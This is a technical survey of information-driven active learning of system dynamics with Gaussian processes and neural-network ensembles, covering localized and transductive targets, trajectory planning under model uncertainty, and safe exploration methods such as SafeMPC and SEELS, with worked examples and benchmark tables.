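Some domains are unbounded. The speed of a cart or the position of a drone, for example, has no natural limit in a model. A GP whose correlations die out with distance learns only about the neighbourhood of its data, so it would need infinitely many samples to be accurate everywhere in such a domain. Capone, Noske and colleagues (2020), in *Localized active learning of Gaussian process state space models*, give this as a reason for choosing a bounded region in advance and learning the dynamics there.

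Capone and colleagues' algorithm, LocAL, covers the region with a grid of reference points and searches for the state-input pair whose observation would give the most information about observations at the grid points. This search ignores whether the system can reach that pair. A planner then uses only the GP's mean prediction to choose ten inputs that bring the predicted path as close as possible to the pair. The system applies the first seven before the search starts again. Capone and colleagues prove a bound on the information lost by missing the target, and this bound goes to zero as the distance to the target does.

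The experiments compared LocAL with a greedy method that sought high entropy, on four simulated systems with 50 starting points each, and measured the model's error at 500 random points in the region. On a one-dimensional system, LocAL had the lower error in every run, although the greedy method had covered much more of the state space. In a surface-exploration problem with an unbounded two-dimensional state, LocAL improved its model considerably within 400 steps, while the greedy method did not improve its model at all. The greedy method could keep finding new uncertain states forever without entering the region. LocAL also did better near the upright position of a pendulum and on a cart with a pole to balance.

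LocAL both plans ahead and targets a region, and the method it is compared with does neither, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects. The surface problem gives the clearest evidence that the regional target itself helps. LocAL also does not count information collected on the way, which was one weakness of the method that drove Buisson-Fenet and colleagues' pendulum to the most uncertain state-input pair.

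Arbelaiz and colleagues do score the whole path. Their criterion, mean marginal mutual information, is the weighted average over predictions in the table of targets, taken over a grid that fills the region. For their feature model it becomes

Σ ρᵢ · ½ E[ln(det C(zᵢ) / det C_Y(zᵢ))]

where C(zᵢ) is the covariance of the predicted change of state at grid point zᵢ, and C_Y(zᵢ) is what that covariance would become after the planned trajectory. Uncertainty about a combination of weights that hardly affects predictions in the region adds almost nothing to this score.

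The test system behaves like a ball in two valleys. Its noisy state has two components and two stable resting points, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a barrier between them. The single input pushes only the second component, which in turn moves the first, and the input is about twice as effective in one valley as in the other. Without help from the input, the state can stay in one valley for a long time and keep producing nearly the same sample. The learner had 250 samples, or 25 seconds, to learn the dynamics for both state components between −2 and 2 and inputs between −3 and 3, a region covered by 3,179 grid points. At each step it ran seven rounds of search, trying 200 input sequences in each round and drawing new ones around the best 25. It then applied only the first input of the best sequence.

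Arbelaiz and colleagues ran this 20 times at each of four planning horizons: 2, 5, 10 and 15 steps. They compared it with no input, a sine wave, white noise (independent random pushes) and pink noise (power concentrated at low frequencies, so successive pushes tend to go the same way). The sine wave and both kinds of noise each had the same power as the learner's inputs in the matching run.

With longer horizons, uncertainty generally fell faster, fewer runs ended with high uncertainty, and the state crossed more readily between the wells. The learner did much better than white noise, and pink noise was the best of the fixed signals. The system's equations suggest why. With both constants of the potential set to 1, a sustained input of a little over 0.5, less than a fifth of the limit, is enough to push the state out of the left well. White noise mostly cancels itself out before the state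 gets over the barrier, while pink noise produces long pushes by chance. A two-step plan ends too early to show the benefit of a long push.

The main measure in this experiment was the learner's own remaining entropy, which is close to the quantity it was maximising. Prediction error followed the same pattern, which makes the result more convincing. But all 20 runs used the same system with different noise, and none of the comparison methods targeted information about the whole function. The experiment therefore supports planning ahead and adapting to the data, but does not show how much the regional target contributed.

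### Targets that the learner cannot sample

A learner may need predictions where it cannot take data. For instance, it may need the dynamics at 65 degrees when the cable limits the pendulum to 60. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem using a sample space S and a target space A, which may lie partly or wholly outside S. Its rule ITL (information-based transductive learning) takes the sample in S with the largest I(f_A; y), and a variant, VTL, takes the one that leaves the smallest total variance over A. Because A can extend beyond S, a learner can also seek information about safety constraints beyond the states known to be safe.

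Data from S can reduce the variance at a target z only down to a floor,

η²(z) = Var[f(z) | f at every point of S]

which is zero inside S and usually positive outside. With the rough kernel exp(−|z − z′|) on a line, perfect knowledge of f on one side of a boundary leaves a variance of 0.18 at a distance of 0.1 beyond it, and 0.63 at a distance of 0.5. With the squared exponential kernel, perfect knowledge on any interval would in principle determine f everywhere, so the floor is zero. This says more about how strong an assumption that kernel is than about what anyone can learn about a pendulum past its cable.

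Hübotter and colleagues prove that both rules approach the floor at all targets. After n samples,

σₙ²(z) ≤ η²(z) + C γ_A,S(n)/√n

for some constant C, where γ_A,S(n) is the largest information that n samples in S can give about A. For targets inside S the floor disappears and the second term improves to a constant times γ_A,S(n)/n. A small target space can make γ_A,S(n) much smaller than the information capacity γₙ for the whole function, which is the theoretical case for needing less data.

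The proof assumes diminishing returns, meaning that a sample adds less information when the learner already has more data. This always holds for information about the whole of f in a GP, but it can fail for a narrower target. In the linear example with weights a and b, a sample at (0, 1) measures b and on its own gives no information about a. After a sample at (1, 1), which measures a + b, the same sample at (0, 1) gives 0.59 nats about a, because the learner can now subtract b. Hübotter and colleagues treat such cases with an approximate version of the assumption. The theorem also assumes that the learner can pick any point of S at every round.

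In the GP experiments, ITL and VTL performed better than sampling where the variance is highest, even when that sampling was restricted to the target space. The most useful sample for learning about a target space can lie outside it. If the function is smooth, samples around the space help to estimate the function's slope and curvature inside it.

### Information about the best trajectory

If the task is known in advance, the learner can narrow the target further. To swing a pendulum up and balance it, a controller needs an accurate model of the dynamics along a good swing, and perhaps nowhere else. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022) targets τ*, the trajectory with the highest total reward. A known reward function defines the task by scoring each transition. τ* is uncertain because it depends on the dynamics f, which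 are uncertain.

The entropy of a whole trajectory is hard to calculate, but mutual information is symmetric, so they use

I(τ*; Y) = H(Y) − E[H(Y | τ*)]

The learner draws several possible dynamics functions from its GP and plans the best trajectory for each. It then adds each trajectory to the data in turn, as if that trajectory had been observed without noise, and scores the planned observations Y by how much less uncertain they become. Observations in regions that none of these trajectories visit score zero, however uncertain f is there, because adding the trajectories does not reduce their uncertainty. A planner maximises this score during exploration, and the learner then switches to maximising reward.

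Mehta and colleagues counted the transitions each method needed to match a planner that knew the true dynamics. The table gives medians over five runs for four of the methods. The two plasma tasks come from simulated fusion control.

| Task | Information about τ* | Information about f | Reward only | Soft actor-critic (no model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 21 | 36 | 46 | 7,000 |
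| Cart-pole swing-up | 131 | 161 | 201 | 32,000 |
| Plasma pressure | 46 | 276 | 76 | 12,000 |
| Plasma pressure and rotation | 201 | over 500 | over 500 | 30,000 |
| Two-joint reaching arm | 251 | over 1,000 | 751 | 23,000 |

They sum this up as needing half the data of strong exploration methods and one two-hundredth of the data of model-free methods. The savings vary widely by task. On the cart-pole, the target saved only about a fifth of the data compared with learning f in general. Across tasks, soft actor-critic needed from about 90 to over 300 times as much data. On the plasma-pressure task and the arm, seeking information about f took longer than simply pursuing reward, which shows that exploration aimed at the wrong thing can be worse than no deliberate exploration.

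The experiments also tested a shortcut that adds up the information from single samples and ignores the overlap described in the two-sample example. With τ* as the target, the shortcut needed 36 transitions instead of 21 on the pendulum, and 76 instead of 46 on plasma pressure. It failed to solve the harder plasma task within 500 transitions.

One competing method could query the dynamics at any state-input pair without driving the system there. It was slightly faster on the cart-pole, equal on the pendulum and the arm, and slower on both plasma tasks. Mehta and colleagues suspect that its optimiser limited its performance, since it only chose the best of a set of random points. The result is therefore weak evidence about the value of being able to sample anywhere.

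### A general model or a targeted one

Learning the whole function produces a model that can be reused, even for tasks nobody has thought of yet, and the learner does not need a reward before it starts. However, it collects some of its data in states that no task will visit, and on an unbounded domain it never finishes learning the function.

A targeted learner doesn't need that data, but its model is accurate only in some regions. Mehta and colleagues' method had the lowest prediction error at the points its controller used, but not at points drawn at random from the whole space. If the reward changes, the controller can enter regions the model never learned. The method also takes a lot of computation, mostly because it has to plan a best trajectory for every sampled function.

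The table of transitions gives a rough idea of when one general model needs less data than a separate targeted model for each task. If every new task needed fresh data, six tasks like plasma pressure, at 46 transitions each, would take as many transitions as the general model's 276. On the cart-pole, where the general model took 161 transitions and the targeted one 131, the general model would need less data in total from the second task onwards. These estimates favour the general model, because data from one task usually help with the next and a model good enough for one task may not be good enough for the others.

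A region is often a sensible compromise, since an engineer may know the range of angles and speeds a machine will work in without knowing what tasks it will perform there. But the region has to be chosen correctly, and a controller that strays outside it relies on predictions that the learner wasn't trying to make accurate. The learner also has to be able to reach the region. If the region is near the top of a pendulum's swing, the planner needs to know the dynamics lower down to get the pendulum there, but a regional score counts information about those dynamics only to the extent that they are correlated with the dynamics inside the region.

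## Planning an informative trajectory with a model that is still wrong

Every score so far is defined on a trajectory, but the learner chooses only the inputs, and the trajectory they produce depends on f. Finding the most informative inputs would therefore require already knowing f. The learner has to predict the trajectory with its current model instead, which is least reliable in the unexplored states where there is most to learn.

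In *Generalized Information Gathering Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Palafox, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that the predicted state depends on what the learner believes about the dynamics, the predicted observation depends on that state, and the learner's next belief depends on that observation. Calculating how uncertain the learner will be at the end of a plan therefore means averaging over everything it might observe under every version of the dynamics it considers possible.

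### The exact problem

This problem has an exact formulation that treats the learner's knowledge as part of the state. Arbelaiz and colleagues define the information state s = (x, m, Ω), where x is the physical state, and m and Ω are the mean and covariance of the unknown weights in their model. This turns the unknown system into a known random system with a much larger state. Although the learner doesn't know f, it knows s at every step. For any input, it can also calculate the probability of each next physical state, and Bayes' rule then gives the new m and Ω.

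Let I(s, u) be the information the learner expects from a single transition, and V_t(s) the most it can expect to collect from step t until the experiment ends at step T. Then

V_t(s) = max over u of { I(s, u) + E[V_{t+1}(s⁺)] }, with V_T(s) = 0

where s⁺ is the next information state. This is the Bellman recursion of ordinary optimal control, which one solves backwards from the last step. Reinforcement learning has the same construction under the name Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use to study rewards for exploration.

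The recursion accounts for how learning the dynamics now improves later choices, as a toy example shows. A cart starts each of two steps at the same place, and a push of size u moves it c·u metres, where c is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The learner wants to know about the floor, and a sample from a narrow strip 3 metres away would give it 1.20 nats. At the first step it can either sample the floor where the cart stands, for 0.30 nats, or make a test push over familiar floor, which reveals only c. The recursion picks the test push. The learner can then use u = 3/c to reach the strip for certain and collect 1.20 nats. If it took the 0.30 nats first, it would have to guess c and would reach the strip half the time, averaging 0.90 nats in total.

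Solving the recursion exactly by dynamic programming is generally impractical for a realistic system. Arbelaiz and colleagues attribute this to the continuous, high-dimensional information state, the nonlinear and random dynamics, and the limits on the inputs. Their experiment has 2 state variables and 150 weights, and the weights' covariance matrix can have 11,325 distinct entries. A table of V with ten values for each of these 11,477 coordinates would need 10^11,477 cells. A GP's posterior is even harder to tabulate because its description grows with every observation.

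### What practical planners leave out

A greedy planner looks only one step ahead. In the version that Buisson-Fenet and colleagues tested, the learner observes the current state x and picks the input u for which the model is most uncertain at (x, u). This avoids the circularity, because the learner doesn't have to predict which states it will visit. But it also ignores where the input leads. Two torques get the same score if the learner has tried them equally rarely, even if one swings the pendulum upwards and the other brakes it.

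The 63% guarantee for greedy sensor placement doesn't apply to a moving system because, as Buisson-Fenet and colleagues point out, the states the system can reach in a given number of steps keep changing.

To look further ahead, the learner has to predict. The cheapest way is to treat the GP's mean as the truth and leave out the noise:

x̂(t+1) = μₙ(x̂(t), u(t))

The learner then searches for the sequence of M inputs with the highest total score along the predicted path. Standard optimal-control software can do this because the problem is now deterministic. The planner doesn't account for the possibility that the system may leave that path, and the prediction error usually grows with the length of the plan. For the cart, the mean of c is 1.5, so the mean-model planner calculates that a push of 2 will reach the strip. Its plan samples the floor first, for a predicted total of 1.50 nats. The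 cart instead stops at 2 or 4 metres, and the learner gets 0.30 nats.

Arbelaiz and colleagues avoid this mistake by averaging the gain over dynamics drawn from the posterior. They reuse the same draws for every candidate sequence of inputs, so that no candidate scores higher just because its draws were favourable. On the cart, no single push reaches the strip under both values of c. This planner accounts for that and correctly estimates the expected gain at 0.90 nats. It still doesn't make the test push, because its candidates are fixed sequences of inputs, and their scores don't include the value of using an observation to choose a later input.

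The planner should also keep each draw of c for the whole trajectory. Suppose the cart makes 20 pushes of size 1 in a row, without returning to its start. It ends up at either 20 or 40 metres. A planner that draws a new value of c for every push predicts about 30 metres, give or take 2 metres, and is almost as overconfident as one that uses the mean.

Another option is to plan for the most favourable dynamics the data allow. This optimistic approach matters mainly for the convergence guarantees.

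### Following a plan or replacing it

Once it has a plan, the learner can apply the whole sequence of inputs and then update its model, an approach Buisson-Fenet and colleagues call "plan and apply". Alternatively, it can apply only the first input, observe the result, update the model and plan again.

Replanning restores some of the feedback that fixed sequences leave out. If the first step happened to reveal c, even the mean-model planner would use the right push at the second step, but it would never choose the first step in order to reveal c. Replanning also limits the double counting caused by keeping σ fixed along the path.

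Replanning at every step takes more computation, since with a 15-step plan it means solving 15 times as many optimisation problems. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues also warn that a learner that can change its plan at every step may behave greedily when many plans score about the same. With plan and apply, the plan length is hard to choose. If the plan is too long, the model gets too few updates, and if it is too short, it covers too few future steps.

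### When planning ahead beat greedy choice

The pendulum results in the earlier sections come from a benchmark by Buisson-Fenet and colleagues, who simulated five systems. The planners used the GP mean to plan 15 steps ahead, or 10 for the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. The table gives the mean final prediction error over 100 runs, or 10 for replanning, which took much longer to compute.

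| System | State components, inputs | Greedy | Plan and apply | Replanning | Pseudorandom signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2, 1 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| Two-link robot arm | 4, 2 | 11.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Unicycle | 6, 2 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 8, 1 | 1.92 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 2.00 |
| Half-cheetah | 18, 6 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Planning the whole path beat greedy choice on all five systems, but the margin varied widely. With replanning, its error was a seventh of the greedy method's on the pendulum, less than half on the robot arm, and only 7% lower on the double pendulum.

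The share of the state space each method covered explains much of this. On the arm, the greedy method covered 16% of the region of interest and the replanning method covered 53%. On the half-cheetah, the figures were 67% and 69%. Planning ahead seems to help most when a system has to build up motion over many steps to reach new states. When almost any input leads to new states, a greedy learner also covers much of the space.

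Replanning was clearly better than plan and apply on the pendulum, somewhat better on the half-cheetah and no better elsewhere. The pseudorandom signal, which uses no model, matched the planners on the arm. Buisson-Fenet and colleagues observe that such signals explored surprisingly well on systems that are close to linear. They set the input limits so that exploration would be neither too easy nor too hard, so the benchmark shows what planning can gain when the choice of method can affect the result.

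### Ending the plan when the prediction becomes unreliable

All these planners look a fixed number of steps ahead, whether the ground in front of them is familiar or not. Reichel and Hirche (2026), in *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes*, let the length of the plan depend on how well the learner can predict it. They work in continuous time, with a system

ẋ(t) = g(x(t), u(t)) + h(x(t))

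where the learner knows g and models the unknown part h with a GP.

They also change what the planner counts. The learner can measure h at any moment, so a path provides a continuous curve of samples. The planner chooses the path that would leave the smallest total variance over the whole domain. For one component of h, the variance left at a point p is approximately

k(p, p) − ∫ k(p, x(t)) a(t) dt

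where the function a solves

∫ k(x(t), x(s)) a(s) ds + α a(t) = k(x(t), p)

This is the usual GP variance formula with integrals along the path in place of sums over data points. A small constant α replaces the noise variance and keeps the equation solvable.

To decide where the plan should end, Reichel and Hirche bound the distance d(t) between the planned path and the real one:

d′(t) = L d(t) + β σ(x(t)), with d(0) = 0

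The first term amplifies the deviation that already exists, and the second adds new deviation wherever the model is uncertain. The plan ends when d reaches a chosen limit M. If σ is constant along the path, this happens at time

T = (1/L) ln(1 + LM/(βσ))

With the experimental values L = 2, β = 0.5 and M = 2, a plan can last 0.29 time units when σ is 10 and 2.2 when σ is 0.1. A plan can therefore run a long way through familiar states, but it ends soon after it enters unfamiliar ones. Solving for an unknown end time is awkward, so the method uses d instead of time as the independent variable. This doesn't change the best path, because the information depends only on which states the path visits, not on how fast it visits them.

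The experiment compared the method with the replanning and plan-and-apply methods from 2020 on a simulated mass on a spring with weak damping. Each figure in the table is the median reduction in the model's error over 15 kernel settings, all with replanning, so higher is better. A model that predicts zero everywhere has an error of 13.4.

| Data at the start | 2020 method (variance along the path) | Variance over the domain, fixed horizon | Variance over the domain, deviation limit |
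|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.66 | 12.71 | 9.41 |
| 100 samples around the starting state | 0.03 | 0.04 | 4.76 |
| 120 samples in a ring around it | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.99 |

With no data, the deviation limit was a disadvantage because it kept plans short when everything was still worth exploring. When there was already data around the starting state, the 2020 method learned almost nothing in most settings, because every path within its 20-step horizon ran through known states and no direction looked better than any other. In this case the deviation limit allowed longer plans, which reached the unknown states beyond.

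The new score on its own helped only for some kernels. In the best quarter of settings with the ring, the fixed-horizon planner that used it reduced the error by at least 5.73, compared with 4.03 for the planner with the deviation limit. In the median setting, the fixed-horizon planner was barely better than the 2020 method.

The evidence comes from a single linear system with noise-free starting data, and β is far below the roughly 4 standard deviations in the earlier example of a calibrated model. In these experiments, the deviation limit is therefore a sensible stopping rule but does not guarantee that the real path stays within M of the plan.

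### Neural networks and disagreement

An exact GP is slow on large datasets and hard to apply to camera images. In these settings, researchers mostly train an ensemble, a set of neural networks that each predict the next state. The networks start from different random weights and are often trained on different subsets of the data. Their predictions tend to agree where there was plenty of data and differ where there was little.

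Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, connected this disagreement to information gain. If the N networks predict the distributions p₁, …, p_N for the next state, their algorithm, MAX, gives a state-input pair the score

H(average of the pᵢ) − average of the H(pᵢ)

This score is the mutual information H(y) − H(y | f), with the ensemble used in place of the posterior over f. If all the networks predict the same distribution for y, even a noisy one, the two terms are equal and the score is zero.

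MAX uses its own model to plan for this score. Its planner draws a network at random for every transition, the kind of redrawing that made the cart's position look too certain. MAX still explored well. In a chain of 50 states, where the two actions had swapped effects in about half of the states, it tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Two methods that reward novelty only after finding it had tried 40% of the transitions after 60 episodes. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot using MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes. By then, robots using the methods that did not plan for novelty had got about halfway.

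*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to camera images with an algorithm called Plan2Explore. The algorithm compresses each image into a latent state, a short list of numbers, and trains five small networks to predict what comes next. The score is the variance of their predictions, which *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) had already used as a reward. Sekar and colleagues justify this score by assuming that every network predicts with the same fixed noise. The second entropy in the mutual information is then constant, and the first grows as the predictions move apart. On 20 control tasks, an agent that had explored without any reward almost matched one that had been given the rewards from the start.

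*EUBRL* (2025) derives variance and mutual information from one formula, which applies a function to the average prediction and subtracts the average of that function over the individual models' predictions. The formula gives mutual information when the function is entropy, and variance when the function is minus the square of the mean.

A small ensemble also distorts the estimate of information. Under the MAX score, the unknown is which of the N networks is right, and no experiment can provide more than ln N nats about that. For five networks, the limit is 1.61 nats for the whole trajectory, but a planner that adds the scores of 15 steps without updating the ensemble can reach 24 nats. The sum is still useful for finding where the networks disagree, but it doesn't measure the information a trajectory would provide.

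Recent work still uses disagreement and has added some theory. *InDRiVE* (2025) rewards disagreement while training a model for autonomous driving, before the car is given a task. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) compares futures sampled from one stochastic model instead of predictions from several networks, and describes the result as a practical bonus rather than an estimate of entropy. This caution seems right because even a perfect model of a noisy system produces futures that differ.

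Caron and colleagues prove that a reward based on information gain converges to zero as data accumulate. For a GP with a Matérn kernel, a common choice for less smooth functions, the rate is n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the number of samples, d is the dimension of z and α measures the smoothness of f. With d = 3 and α = 2, reducing the reward tenfold would take about 3,200 times as much data. The proof assumes conditions under which the data eventually identify f, and the rate applies to passive or random sampling. The result doesn't show that an agent following the reward will collect suitable data, which is the difficult part when the agent has to drive the system to each sample.

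### How far disagreement can be trusted

Caron and colleagues also show a case where disagreement works as intended. They trained an ensemble on a simple curve with plenty of data and extra noise in the middle. The total entropy of the predictions was high in the middle because of the noise, while the information score stayed low there and rose where data were missing. But that test involved single predictions, whereas a planner feeds each prediction into the next.

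In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested long chains of predictions in the type of latent model that *Plan2Explore* uses. They trained the model on four simulated control tasks and used it to predict 50 steps at a time. When they started it in unfamiliar states, disagreement was high at first, then quickly fell to the level of familiar states, even though the predicted body positions were drifting further from the true ones. The predicted path had moved back towards states that were common in training. In the same situation, an ensemble that worked directly with positions and velocities gave unstable predictions, and its uncertainty was high.

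Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, studied a model that predicts how a T-shaped block moves when a robot pushes it. One step ahead, disagreement was a fair guide to which predictions were poor, with a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and the real error in the simulator. By 15 steps the correlation had fallen to 0.22. Disagreement kept growing along the imagined path, unlike in the latent models that Berger and colleagues tested, but it had become a poor guide to which predictions were bad.

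Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery. The prediction error almost tripled, while disagreement among the networks fell by 23%. A change of lighting, which doesn't affect the block, raised disagreement by 13%. Disagreement didn't rise on the slippery floor because the networks made almost no use of the block's motion in the preceding images, which was the only sign of the change. A more varied ensemble probably wouldn't help, because if all the networks ignore that motion, it can't make their predictions differ. Comparing each prediction with the outcome did reveal the change, but a learner can only make that comparison after taking the step, which is too late to help choose it.

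Neither study included an agent that explored by disagreement, and Khan and Šiljak used only three briefly trained networks and a single task. The results still matter for planning, because if predicted paths drift back to familiar states, a planner will underrate the trajectories that would really have left them. An agent sent to learn about friction could rate a slippery floor as less informative than an ordinary one. Shorter plans with frequent replanning rely less on long chains of predictions, but short plans also kept the greedy learner's pendulum close to the bottom of its swing.

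## Why informative trajectories suit safe learning

So far, a wrong prediction has cost the learner nothing worse than a wasted plan. If a cable limits the pendulum's swing, a wrong prediction can break it while the model is still poor. Maximising information suits this situation because the uncertainty that makes a trajectory informative is also what rules out many actions that are in fact safe. The argument has four steps:

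1. The learner may take an action only if every dynamics function consistent with its data would keep the system within its limits.
2. Narrower confidence bounds leave fewer such functions, so more actions pass this test.
3. The data that narrow the bounds must come from trajectories that already pass it.
4. Each safe run should therefore be the one that narrows the bounds most.

### A worked case

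Take a cart that must not go past position 1.0. The model predicts that a certain push will bring it to 0.7, and the confidence multiplier is 2. If the model uncertainty σ for that push is 0.2, the upper bound is 0.7 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.1. Some dynamics consistent with the data would carry the cart past the limit, so the learner may not try the push. If σ were 0.1, the bound would be 0.9 and the learner could go ahead. Halving the standard deviation of a normal variable lowers its entropy by ln 2, so the two cases differ by 0.69 nats of information about where the push leads. (The bound covers f alone. If there are random disturbances, they need a margin of their own.)

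The learner can't get this information by trying the forbidden push, so it has to sample a related one. Suppose a gentler push has a predicted position of 0.5 and the same σ of 0.2. Its bound is 0.9, so the learner may try it. With the squared exponential kernel, a noise variance of 0.001 and no other data nearby, one sample half a length-scale from the forbidden push reduces σ for that push to 0.1. A sample a full length-scale away reduces it only to 0.16, which leaves the forbidden push's bound at 1.02, still just over the limit.

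An observation also moves the prediction, so narrower bounds don't always let the learner certify the action as safe. In the half-length-scale case, the learner's model gives about a 72% chance that the new bound will be below 1.0. Otherwise, the push appears to lead closer to the limit than expected, and the learner still can't take it. Certifying an action takes more information when its safety margin is small. If the push actually leads to 0.95, the learner needs a σ of 0.025 to certify it, which takes three halvings of σ, or 2.1 nats.

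An action that has passed the test should keep passing it. The multiplier can grow and the prediction can move, so the learner has to keep its earlier bounds and rule out any function that violates one of them. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) uses safe sets of this kind, which never shrink.

### A certified way back

Checking safety one step at a time isn't enough, because a cart moving fast at 0.9 is within its limit of 1.0 but may be unable to stop before reaching it. Koller and colleagues deal with this in their SafeMPC algorithm. MPC stands for model predictive control, the engineering name for replanning at every step. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extends the algorithm.

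SafeMPC relies on the backup controller introduced earlier. Its safe set consists of states from which that controller keeps the system within its limits forever. Every state the system might reach under a plan must lie within the limits, and every state in which the plan might end must lie in the safe set, a condition called returnability.

After applying the first input, the learner looks for a new plan that meets both conditions. If it can't find one, it follows the rest of the old plan back to the safe set, where the backup controller takes over. Koller and colleagues use this certified way back at every step to prove by induction that the system is δ-safe. The proof doesn't depend on the plan's purpose, so the learner can maximise information without affecting the guarantee.

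Using the backup controller alone would also be safe, but its data would soon stop being useful. The input it applies is a fixed function of the state, so its samples, like those of the perfect regulator, cover only a small subset of the possible state-input pairs.

A simpler method, which chooses the most informative input and then replaces it with the nearest safe one, can leave the learner stuck in one state. Koller and colleagues give an example in which a point moves along the integers by −1, 0 or 1 per step and may not go below 0. The reward is highest at −1 and second highest at 1. From 0, the preferred move is to −1 and the nearest safe input is to stay put, so the point remains at 0 for ever, although moving to 1 is safe. If the rewards were information, the learner would keep sampling the same state. SafeMPC avoids this by including the safety conditions in the planning problem.

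### How uncertainty spreads along a plan

To check a plan, the learner has to work out which states it might lead to. SafeMPC encloses the possible states after each step in an ellipsoid. To compute the next ellipsoid, it applies a linear approximation of a known physics model to the current one, shifts the result by the GP's mean prediction and enlarges it to cover the remaining errors. Koller and colleagues assume that the system is deterministic and only the observations are noisy.

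With a single state component, the ellipsoid is an interval. If the physics model is linear with slope a, the half-width r of the interval follows

r(t+1) = |a| r(t) + L r(t) + βσ

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the part of the dynamics that the physics model leaves out, and σ is the model uncertainty at the centre of the interval. This is a step-by-step counterpart of Reichel and Hirche's bound on the distance between a planned path and the real one. The table uses a = 1, L = 0.2 and β = 2.

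| Half-width after | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.025, fixed inputs | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| σ = 0.0125, fixed inputs | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| σ = 0.025, with feedback | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Suppose the safe set has a half-width of 0.3 and the learner aims its plan at the centre. With σ at 0.025 and fixed inputs, the learner can certify plans of up to four steps. Halving σ raises this limit to six. By gathering information, the learner can therefore plan longer excursions as well as bolder single actions.

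The last row adds a feedback rule that cancels half of any deviation from the plan. The half-width then never exceeds 0.18, however long the plan is. SafeMPC uses feedback of this kind because intervals for fixed inputs can quickly become unreasonably large.

### The pendulum experiment

Koller and colleagues tested SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum, this time balanced upright. Its motor is too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle, so the pendulum must not fall over if it is to return to the safe set. The physics model understated the mass and omitted friction, and the learner started with 25 samples from inside the safe set. They measured the mutual information between the samples and the unknown part of the dynamics.

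In the version with resets, the learner could start each sample from any state. It picked the most uncertain state-input pair from which it could certify a return. This amounts to sensor placement with a safety test, since the pendulum never had to travel to the sample.

With a return path of one step, the information soon levelled off because the learner could go only one step outside the safe set. Return paths of four steps worked best. Longer paths gave less information at first because too much uncertainty built up by their last step, but they overtook the short ones once the model had improved. For this reason, Koller and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon during learning.

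In the version without resets, the pendulum ran for 200 iterations, and each sample began where the last one ended. Koller and colleagues tried return paths of one to five steps with two planners. One planner scored only the next state-input pair. The other also planned a five-step exploration path and summed the standard deviations along it. The exploration path had to share only its first input with the return path, but the score penalised differences between the two.

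Planning the exploration path gave much more information, except when the return path had only one step. Four-step returns were again the best, slightly better than five-step returns after 200 iterations. Three-step returns did about as well as these for the first 50 iterations but much worse after that.

These results agree with the earlier benchmark, in which planning a whole path beat greedy choice. They also show how safety can limit learning, since with one-step returns the learner had no certified way to reach most of the regions that were still uncertain. But the experiment didn't include a safe learner that ran without the information score, so it can't show how much the score contributed. Koller and colleagues also based the safe set on the true region where the backup controller works, which wouldn't be known in practice.

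Planning a return path reduced failures in a separate task, moving a cart with a balanced pole along a rail. A controller without a return path, which only kept the estimated probability of a violation low, failed in 87.5% of runs when it planned 5 steps ahead, 10.4% at 10 steps and 18.7% at 15. SafeMPC with a two-step return had no failures, although 48 runs per setting cannot rule out a true failure rate of a few per cent. SafeMPC performed worse when both planned 10 steps ahead, with a final cost of 661, compared with 164 for the other controller's successful runs. At 15 steps, the costs were almost equal, at 163 and 153.

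### Exploring until the task is safe

Lew and colleagues use safe exploration to prepare a robot to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. At first, the robot's dynamics are too uncertain for any plan to pass the safety test. Their algorithm, SEELS, looks for a plan that avoids the obstacles and ends at the goal under all dynamics consistent with the data. If it finds one, the robot carries it out. If not, the robot follows an informative trajectory that returns to the initial safe set, and the algorithm updates the model and tries again.

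SEELS scores exploration plans by the fixed-model sum S, which Lew and colleagues found to be a good enough guide. It also tries several plan lengths and keeps the most informative plan, because under tight limits a longer plan doesn't always yield more information.

They consider SafeMPC's propagation of uncertainty too cautious, because it lets the dynamics differ from one step to the next. In the earlier example, a push of size u moves the cart by c·u metres. Suppose c could be anywhere between 1 and 2. A push of 1 followed by a push of −1 returns the cart to its start, whatever c is. But a step-by-step worst-case analysis allows c to be 1 for one push and 2 for the other, so the cart could end up anywhere within a metre of its start.

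SEELS instead simulates up to 2,500 random choices of weights and disturbances, keeping the weights fixed throughout each trajectory, and draws a convex boundary around the resulting states. A finite number of simulations can miss the worst case, and Lew and colleagues suspect that this caused most of the failures at low noise. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a similar idea for GPs. With enough samples, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics everywhere, so constraints that hold for all the samples also hold for the real system. The proof can require very many samples, but far fewer were enough in practice.

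Lew and colleagues tested SEELS on 250 simulated problems in which a free-floating robot carried an unknown payload past obstacles. Total mass ranged from 25 to 60 kg, and the payload could shift the centre of mass by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal without violating any limit. With δ = 0.1, the theory guarantees a success probability of at least 90%, provided a certified plan to the goal eventually exists.

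| Method | Exploration runs | Success, low noise | Success, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEELS with learned features | 2.3 to 2.4 | 93.2% | 90.0% |
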